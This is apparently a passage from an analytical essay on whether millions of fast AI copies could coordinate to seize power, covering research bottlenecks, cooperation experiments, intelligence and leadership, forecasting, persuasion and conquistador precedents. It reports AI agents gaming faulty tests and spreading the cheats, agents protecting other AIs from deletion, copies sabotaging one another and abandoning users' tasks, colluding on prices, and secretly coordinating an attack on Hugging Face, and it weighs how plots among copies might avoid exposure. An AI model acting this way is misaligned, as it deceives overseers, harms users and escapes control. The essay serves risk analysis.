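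*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of completed code changes per person within a year. The researchers tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

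The number of changes each reviewer had to handle also doubled. The company dealt with this partly by letting automated tools do more of the reviewing, while human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Human review was therefore a bottleneck that the company could ease without obvious harm, whereas a factory's delivery time would be much harder to shorten. Weaker human review matters for safety because a hostile AI would benefit if people stopped reading its work carefully.

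Scientists face more physical delays. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with data on how people use Google's AI. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about a fifth more work if everything else went at the same pace.

Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports further results from the survey of 637 scientists. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its answers. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the responses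 are the scientists' own impressions.

The gains are much larger where a computer can check the work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The work had few bottlenecks because the old program already showed what the new one should do, and a computer could test the new code immediately. Nobody had to find out what customers wanted or persuade them to buy a new product.

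Faster thinking can also speed up some mathematics. DeBardeleben gives the example of a long-standing puzzle, which is to build the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are too many steps apart. A computer can check each new network without waiting for an experiment. A public table lists the best known answers to 126 versions of the puzzle. Between January and early October 2026, people replaced records in the table 192 times, improving 80 of the 126 answers, though AI may not explain all of these improvements.

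Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions and includes estimates of how much AI could increase output in different fields. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the company's model predicts that AI able to do all non-physical work could increase output 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics. The increase would be three to four times in biology and chemistry, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical tasks. For the AI available in 2026, the estimates were about two times in computing and 1.4 times in chemistry.

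Under the bottleneck formula, a single project with 40 per cent physical work could run at most 2.5 times as fast as before. Anthropic's figure is higher, presumably because it measures output for a fixed budget. A laboratory that saved money on thinking could spend it on more people and equipment, and so run more experiments without finishing any one of them sooner.

### Where speed could bring power

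Whether AI could take over depends largely on which activities could give it money, weapons or influence before people stopped it. The table lists six of these activities, ordered roughly from least to most delayed by the outside world.

| Activity | What it waits for | What faster thinking could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including hacking | Computers to run tests; people to review or adopt the result | Almost everything, if nobody has to approve or adopt it |
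| Finance | Prices to move, investors to provide money | Short-term trading and analysis |
| Persuasion | People to read, reply and decide whom to trust | Preparing messages and planning replies |
| Weapons research | Materials, equipment and physical tests | Design and simulation, and most work on cyber weapons |
| Politics | Meetings, elections and allies | Strategy, drafting and decisions in a crisis |
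| Manufacturing | Machines, deliveries and construction | Product design and scheduling |

Hacking needs less cooperation than ordinary software development. A company that writes a new program has to persuade people to use it, but a hacker only has to get one attack to work. The target can still slow the hacker down, for instance by disconnecting a machine.

Finance has few physical delays, but a fast trader still has to be right. A trader who did a year's thinking overnight would still not know whether a company's next product will sell. The amount of trading the market can absorb also limits the profit from quick trades.

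The listener limits how fast persuasion can go. A model could plan a conversation in seconds, but a person might take weeks to trust a stranger enough to break the law for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, extra speed would let an AI approach more people but would not make each person much easier to persuade.

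Weapons research and manufacturing have the hardest physical limits. Engineers can simulate a missile many times in a day, but they still need to build it and test whether it flies. A leading-edge chip takes about three months to make, and a new chip factory takes years to build. AI copies that wanted more hardware than the world already had would have to wait for new factories, however quickly they designed the chips.

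Political delays are less fixed. Elections usually follow a calendar, and coalitions take time to form, but in a crisis leaders sometimes make major decisions within hours. An adviser who could prepare a convincing plan in minutes might then have unusual influence, because other advisers would still be gathering information.

A hostile AI could avoid some of the slowest work, such as building its own factories, by buying or hacking into what others had already built, as Karnofsky's copies would. But this would depend on the owners failing to notice or being unable to take back control.

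## Whether many copies would act together

A million copies that each cared only about finishing their own work would have little reason to act together, however fast they thought. Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes depends on copies coordinating against people, which he assumes from the start. A common objection is that if many companies and governments had AI, their systems would hold one another in check. Karnofsky relies on the same assumption when he replies that this balance of power would not help if AIs everywhere were willing to team up against people. If they were not, a hostile group would face a much larger population of copies working for its opponents.

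### Why copies might cooperate unusually well

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered brain emulations copied from one person. He called a group of them a superorganism if every member would sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Someone could save an emulation with the right loyalties, test it in staged situations and then run as many copies of it as they liked. A copy's values might drift with experience, so each would work for a short time before a fresh copy from the same saved state replaced it. Shulman thought such a group could staff a whole army, civil service and police force with like-minded copies, and that its members could keep agreements with each other without courts.

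He gave the example of two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses by running new copies on new hardware, so its members would consider the war no worse than the deletions of a normal day.

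AI copies already have some of these advantages. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies don't need years of education, can share their code and records directly, and presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Some agents also side with one another without being told to. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found agents that tried to save other AIs from deletion.

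Copies might even cooperate without caring about one another, because each knows that the others reason as it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are certain to make the same choice, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so cooperating looks better. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.

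*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that cooperate safely by reading each other's code. The simplest cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Another, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that the proof they need exists. Language models cannot prove that other models will cooperate, so they would have to rely on an unproven belief that they think alike.

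*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models act on that belief by telling each model how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. But GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100.

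Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues' mathematical model suggests a reason. Its guarantee of a good outcome depends on the chance that every other player makes the same change you do. If each player matches you 99 per cent of the time, that chance is 99 per cent with one other player but only 37 per cent with 99 others.

### Why the same mind might not mean the same side

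Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that copies with the same training would coordinate a bit better, but thought this would make organisations somewhat larger, not worldwide. Copies with identical values could still coordinate poorly. Copies that adapted to different jobs might also develop different values, and replacing them all with copies of one central mind would lose what each had learned. He added that people already get most of the benefits Shulman described from contracts, property and trade.

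A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that copies with the same values would still conflict if each put itself first. AI copies that each wanted to finish their own task would conflict in the same way.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that produced this conflict. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and killing one another's programs. With two older models, most of the fights ended by force or never ended, whereas with the newest, Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. The Mythos 5 copies were therefore better at cooperating, but in several of those runs they held a contest between the three languages, and the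 losers gave up the task their users had set them.

Copies can also fail to pool their information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that those given to all four pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models withheld help from teammates even when helping put them at no disadvantage. OpenAI's o3 often treated information as a bargaining advantage in its private reasoning.

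Copies also share blind spots. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for space on a shared computer system all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. If one copy can't see a flaw in a plan, a million copies may miss it too. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to make copies more varied eventually.

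### What more minds add to research

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them do the same work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives the standard rule:

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × N^λ

Here N is research effort, which we can treat as the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra researchers add at any one time. If λ were 1, a million copies would make progress a million times as fast as one. If λ were 0.5, they would make progress only a thousand times as fast, the same as a thousand copies that never duplicated each other's work.

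Estimates of λ differ widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. Older studies collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.1 to 0.56. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75.

| Value of λ | Extra progress from doubling the researchers | Researchers without duplication that a million copies would equal |
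|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 32,000 |

These estimates are based on human researchers, and nobody has measured a million copies of one mind. Easy communication between copies might raise the exponent, but similar thinking might lower it. Making copies faster doesn't duplicate work the way adding copies does. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many copies make progress only 3.2 times as fast, while making every copy ten times faster would speed up all the thinking tenfold.

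Trammell argues that even this rule overstates what very large numbers of researchers could achieve, because it implies that enough of them could make unlimited progress. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, make and test several improvements one after another. He expects AI to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. After that, he expects the limit to rise only as the tools for coordinating them improve.

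Research gains unusually little from large numbers of copies, though, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing. In customer service, a conversation with a second customer is about as useful as the first. A million copies could also watch a million people, or approach a million possible accomplices, with little need to talk to one another.

### When teams of agents beat a single agent

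*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving each the same total amount of computing. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81 per cent higher than one agent, because they could research several questions at once. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Many of these tasks needed only a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used up their computing on messages about them. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. These results show that coordinating copies uses computing that could otherwise go to the task, but because the total was fixed, they do not show that extra copies do harm.

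In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours on problems where a computer could score every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten scored 27 per cent higher on average than 100 agents working alone, and did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the four tasks where they also tested a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent. On all four, a single team of 100 also did worse than a single team of 64.

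Agents did better working together on one task, where a team of ten averaged 79 points and the best of ten separate agents averaged 69. But large groups tend to settle on one approach, while separate teams provide several chances of a lucky result. The value of extra chances shrinks quickly, though. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a million attempts is less than twice as far above the average as the best of a hundred.

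Other experiments found similar limits. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four tasks, by 21 per cent in one case, but then their progress mostly flattened. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tried up to 32 agents on software projects and found that the cost per agent was lowest with about eight, but they didn't measure the quality of the work. Eight workers form 28 pairs who might need to talk, and a million form about 500 billion, so any large group needs managers or separate teams. But Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when one agent assigned the work.

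Newer models coordinate better in some ways. Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together. Two older models produced hundreds of conflicting changes, and their successors avoided conflict mostly by working in separate files. Sonnet 5 was the first model whose agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, although all the games were bad.

Large groups of agents already do fairly well at hacking, which matters more to a takeover. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and they found 266. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But in the parts of the code that agents working separately had also searched, the group found about as many flaws as the separate agents did for the same amount of computation.

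### How cheating spreads

Copies may also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

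When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

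Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. Only 20 per cent of warned agents copied a cheat that nobody had judged, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

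The habit carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Starting fresh copies therefore removed most of the effect. Shulman proposed doing this to keep a superorganism loyal, but people could also use it to break bad habits in their agents.

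Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent within three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

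That last result is a reason not to treat the spread as inevitable. About four-fifths of the agents also ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### From copying to a common goal

The agents in these experiments cheated to get their own code to pass, not to advance a shared project, and none gained anything when a teammate cheated too. Similarly, drivers may speed when they see others speeding, without conspiring. Copies trying to take power together would have to divide the work and keep to the plan even when one of them could do better for itself by dropping out.

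Copies of one model can also take opposite sides. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* describes 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread to the remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. Other agents exposed the fakes, warned their peers, refused to work and filed complaints that nobody was reading.

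The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to a joint project. Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Notebookcheck, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents gave up their own remaining chance of success to run experiments for the group, much as members of Shulman's superorganism would. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, shows how a typical agent found the board and then joined in (METR, 2026). But the agents had a common aim from the start because they were all taking the same test, while a million copies working for different customers would first have to find one.

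### Trust, training and defection

Human organisations spend a great deal on problems that copies would mostly avoid. A new employee may need months to become useful, and can then leave for a competitor. Managers hire auditors and write contracts because they can't tell who is honest. But people have had a long time to develop ways of trusting strangers. Anthropic notes that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", which makes it harder for them to deal with a copy whose instructions they don't know.

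Price-fixing shows that agents with a simple, shared interest can cooperate without loyalty to one another if they can see what the others are doing. Human cartels often break down because a member secretly undercuts the others or confesses to the authorities. Anthropic had between three and eight AI agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

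The more people join a plot, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each of a million conspirators independently had a one-in-a-million chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent. Copies' choices are not independent. If one copy would keep the secret in a given situation, most others in the same situation probably would too, so a plot among copies could grow much larger before one of them gave it away.

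The same similarity would help investigators. They could put one saved copy through a staged plot thousands of times and, unless it realised that the plot was staged, learn a lot about all the others from its choices. They could not do this with a human conspirator, who would remember the earlier tests. The copies in a real firm would also have different instructions and histories, and as the split among DeepMind's agents suggests, a warning from just one of them might be enough to expose a plot if somebody was listening.

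## Whether intelligence brings power

Even if the million copies acted together and nobody exposed them, each would be only as able as a good professional, and good professionals rarely run countries. Sceptics add that the cleverest people don't run them either. Physicists and mathematicians, for example, often advise governments but seldom lead them. Sceptics therefore doubt that great intelligence would bring machines more power than it brings people.

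### How clever leaders are

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where about 90 per cent of young men once took a two-day army assessment. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with their later careers. The men first took a written reasoning test similar to an IQ test. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored in the middle or above and gave each a leadership score for qualities such as perseverance, initiative and calm under stress. Good results led to better postings, so the men had reason to try.

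The table shows how many standard deviations each group's 2011 average was above the average for all men tested. About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Barak and Edelman converted the cognitive scores this way, and the leadership figures were calculated the same way.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 0.75 |
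| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Academic economists | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 0.7 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average mayor did better on the written test than about 73 per cent of men, and the average doctor better than about 88 per cent. Politicians score slightly higher when Dal Bó and colleagues pool six elections from 1991 to 2010, at 0.68 for mayors and 0.84 for members of parliament. Doctors still score higher than both, which is not surprising because medical schools select students largely by grades, and grades reward much the same abilities as the army's written test.

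Intelligence seems to help people rise in politics. Average intelligence scores increased at each step from failed council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Councillors also outscored their brothers, and this gap was about 70 per cent as large as the gap between councillors and men in general, so a privileged family cannot explain most of the difference.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same army records in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The typical head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17 per cent of men for cognitive ability and in the top 5 per cent for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. But managers who had a better combination than that and did not run a large company outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one.

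Studies of leadership in general also find a modest relationship between intelligence and leadership. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of ability in many of the studies. The corrected figure means that intelligence accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in leadership.

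### What these data leave out

These results suggest that a single copy would struggle to gain power through ability alone. They are much weaker evidence about a million fast copies, because they only compare people with one another. The average mayor and the average doctor differ by about nine points on an IQ scale, and no Swedish conscript thought ten times faster than the others. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, because nearly all of them are tall, but it would give them a large advantage over a team of children.

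The data also don't separate ability from ambition. Most doctors never try to become mayor, so the fact that few are mayors doesn't show that they would fail if they tried. A better test would compare clever and average people who wanted power equally, since hostile copies are all assumed to want it.

Swedish politicians also rose within a society that already accepted them as members. They could reach office only through a party, whose local members choose the candidates. AI copies could not stand for election. But outsiders sometimes take power without anyone's approval, and we can't learn how much intelligence helps outsiders do this from a correlation measured among Swedes.

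### Clever people and clever countries

The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence does far more for groups than for individuals. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), he estimated that 30 extra IQ points would raise a person's wage by about 30 per cent and a country's average wage by about 700 per cent. Jones attributes the difference to spillovers. People with higher scores tend to save and cooperate more, which benefits everyone who lives among them.

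If Jones is right, a population of copies could do more than data on individual leaders suggest. A copy could gain a great deal from having a million able and cooperative neighbours, even if being slightly cleverer than them would help it little.

The national data are weak, however. Many of the figures come from the psychologist Richard Lynn, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for some countries. He put the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, while a 2010 review by Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas put it at about 82. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because wealth improves schooling, nutrition and health, which all raise test scores. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, which is too fast for genetic change to explain.

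In earlier work with Joel Schneider, Jones estimated that the effect of IQ on each worker's own productivity explains only about a sixth of the inequality in income between countries. Spillovers might explain some of the rest, as might good government, which could both make a country richer and raise its test scores. Even if the spillovers are large, a clever nation keeps most of the benefit because it has its own land, laws and army, whereas much of the benefit from AI copies would go to whoever owned the computers.

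### Can AI foresee events better than people?

Anyone who wants power needs to foresee what others will do and persuade some of them to help. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. They think that both tasks involve a lot of "irreducible error", because events and people are partly random, and that trained people already come close to the limit this sets. Barak and Edelman's argument about chaos supports a similar conclusion.

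Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting concerns geopolitical events such as elections, and they are most confident about teams of people who have simple automated tools. The natural comparison for AI is therefore with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two using the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80 per cent to an event that occurred would score 0.04, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

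In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI model, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026. Slightly sooner, in July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

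The human results in this comparison were out of date, since the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they had also worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss and update their predictions in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. But the objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is strongest for teams.

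Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems do little more than copy market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this on 423,396 forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each question, and 442 of the 527 entries did worse than if they had repeated it. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better than the price, and neither did the superforecasters. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

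AI can still add information to market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 questions, but its forecasts and the prices combined were more accurate than the prices alone. The system had therefore found information that traders had missed or underused.

Live tournaments avoid the problem of the old human baseline. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It combines each team's predictions into one forecast per question. A score below zero means the professionals did better. In the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored between −9 and −20. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from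 −4.87 to 2.37.

The summer results were closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Large numbers did not help the bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, because the weaker bots dragged down the stronger ones.

By December 2026, AI had matched trained people but had not clearly passed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had narrowly survived. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls their prediction a great test case. If AI levels off at about the ability of the best people, there may be a limit close to human performance. If it keeps improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also have underestimated what AI can do in other fields. According to the essay, the answer should be fairly clear within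 a year and decisive within two.

Even at equal accuracy, AI would have the advantages of speed and numbers. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that consulted 212 sources and produced a forecast in five minutes for $8. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen says AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A government can hire a team of superforecasters for its most important decisions, but a million copies of an AI could make forecasts for every decision they made.

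Such forecasts can also earn money, at least for a while. According to Astral Codex Ten, the founder of an AI forecasting company said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Copies that wanted to finance a takeover this way would face the same limit.

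### Can AI talk people into things?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion applies only to requests that go against people's interests. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about AI's powers of manipulation. They point out that adults struggle to talk a dog out of a bone or a small child out of a toy, despite being much cleverer than either. But an adult can offer the dog something better in exchange, and AI copies with money could make people offers too.

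AI is good at changing opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by quickly giving them a lot of relevant information. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A fast thinker with a good memory would be well suited to this kind of persuasion.

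Some comparisons between AI and people put the people at a disadvantage. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved opinions on immigration by 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate. But the advocate appeared in a 30-to-60-second video, while the chatbots could answer each person's objections.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a fairer contest. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, and the researchers offered the best persuaders large cash rewards and time to prepare. The AI was still more persuasive. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion,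 at least in written conversation.

Persuading people to move a slider from 40 to 50 does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people lose nothing by moving it. They made this criticism of an earlier experiment, in which the costliest request was to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. The stakes in later experiments have not been much higher. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people earned a $1 bonus each time they resisted bad advice and chose the option that was best for them. Someone who would give up a dollar after a friendly chat might still refuse to hand over a company's passwords and risk prison.

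Researchers cannot ethically ask an AI to talk volunteers into ruining themselves, so the most important form of the prediction may stay untested. Fraud gives some idea of what is possible. Americans reported losing more than $6.5 billion to investment fraud in 2024, often to strangers they had met online. The criminals contacted large numbers of people and concentrated on the few who responded, so they did not need to be more persuasive than even the best trained person.

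Copies could do the same on a larger scale. If one person in 10,000 would help them, they could find a hundred accomplices by approaching a million people. But the other 999,900 would not help, and some of them would tell the police. Greater skill at persuasion would help mainly by letting the copies approach fewer people. The experiments on political opinions don't show how much skill that would take.

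### How much material can skill outweigh?

Chess is a rare case where skill can be measured against resources. Barak and Edelman note that even the best human players cannot meaningfully compete with a program running on an ordinary laptop when both sides have equal pieces. The stronger side can make the game fairer by starting with fewer pieces, which players call giving odds. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, so each side starts with 39 points besides its king.

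In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a different small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 it gave an extra knight to the grandmaster David Smerdon, a much weaker player than Nakamura, and lost the match 5–1. A knight is worth three of the 39 points of material each side starts with, or about 8 per cent. That advantage was enough for Smerdon to beat a program that would have beaten him almost every time on equal terms.

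How far skill can make up for missing pieces depends partly on how the stronger side uses it. An ordinary chess program chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so when it is a knight down it may allow simple exchanges that leave it in a hopeless position. Programmers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, to start without a piece and keep the position complicated, so that people make more mistakes. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games while a knight down. They have less of an advantage in slow games, because people make fewer mistakes when they have plenty of time.

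These programs play chess both better and faster than people, so their results probably overstate what speed alone could achieve. A game from 1999 is better evidence of what large numbers can achieve. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against a team of more than 50,000 people, who had a day to choose each move by vote. They played far better than most of them could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. The team had no good way to combine its members' best ideas, and copies of an AI might do this better.

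Politics differs from chess in ways that help both sides. Unlike a chess player, who cannot recruit new pieces, copies could earn money and win allies, so a small early advantage might grow. Chess players also know they are playing and can see the whole board, whereas copies could prepare for months while people took them for ordinary workers.

But the rules of chess forbid most of what people could do in a real conflict. A losing player may not ask a computer for help, bring in more pieces or switch off the opponent, but a government could do all of these. The copies could not practise against real governments the way AlphaZero practised chess against itself. They would also start with a much greater disadvantage than a missing knight, because people would own nearly all the land, weapons and factories, as well as the computers the copies ran on.

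## Conquests by small forces

Some human conquerors started from a position almost as weak. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. A little over two years later, he and his allies captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which had ruled several million people.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this campaign and two others to argue that a small AI could take over much of the world. He was replying to a view he had heard from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others, that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined. On that view, an AI that started in one laboratory would need godlike technology or much faster growth than the rest of the world.

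Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, and their weapons and diplomacy were only somewhat better than their opponents'. They knew little about the places they attacked and kept fighting other Europeans along the way. They also had ordinary human minds, so they did not win through a higher kind of intelligence.

### Four campaigns

Cortés had no permission to conquer Mexico. The governor of Cuba had backed the expedition for trade, according to the historian Alistair Hennessy in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* (1993). On his way inland, Cortés fought and then allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state and old enemy of the Aztecs. In November 1519 the Aztec emperor Moctezuma let Cortés into Tenochtitlan, an island city of about 200,000 people, and Cortés took him hostage.

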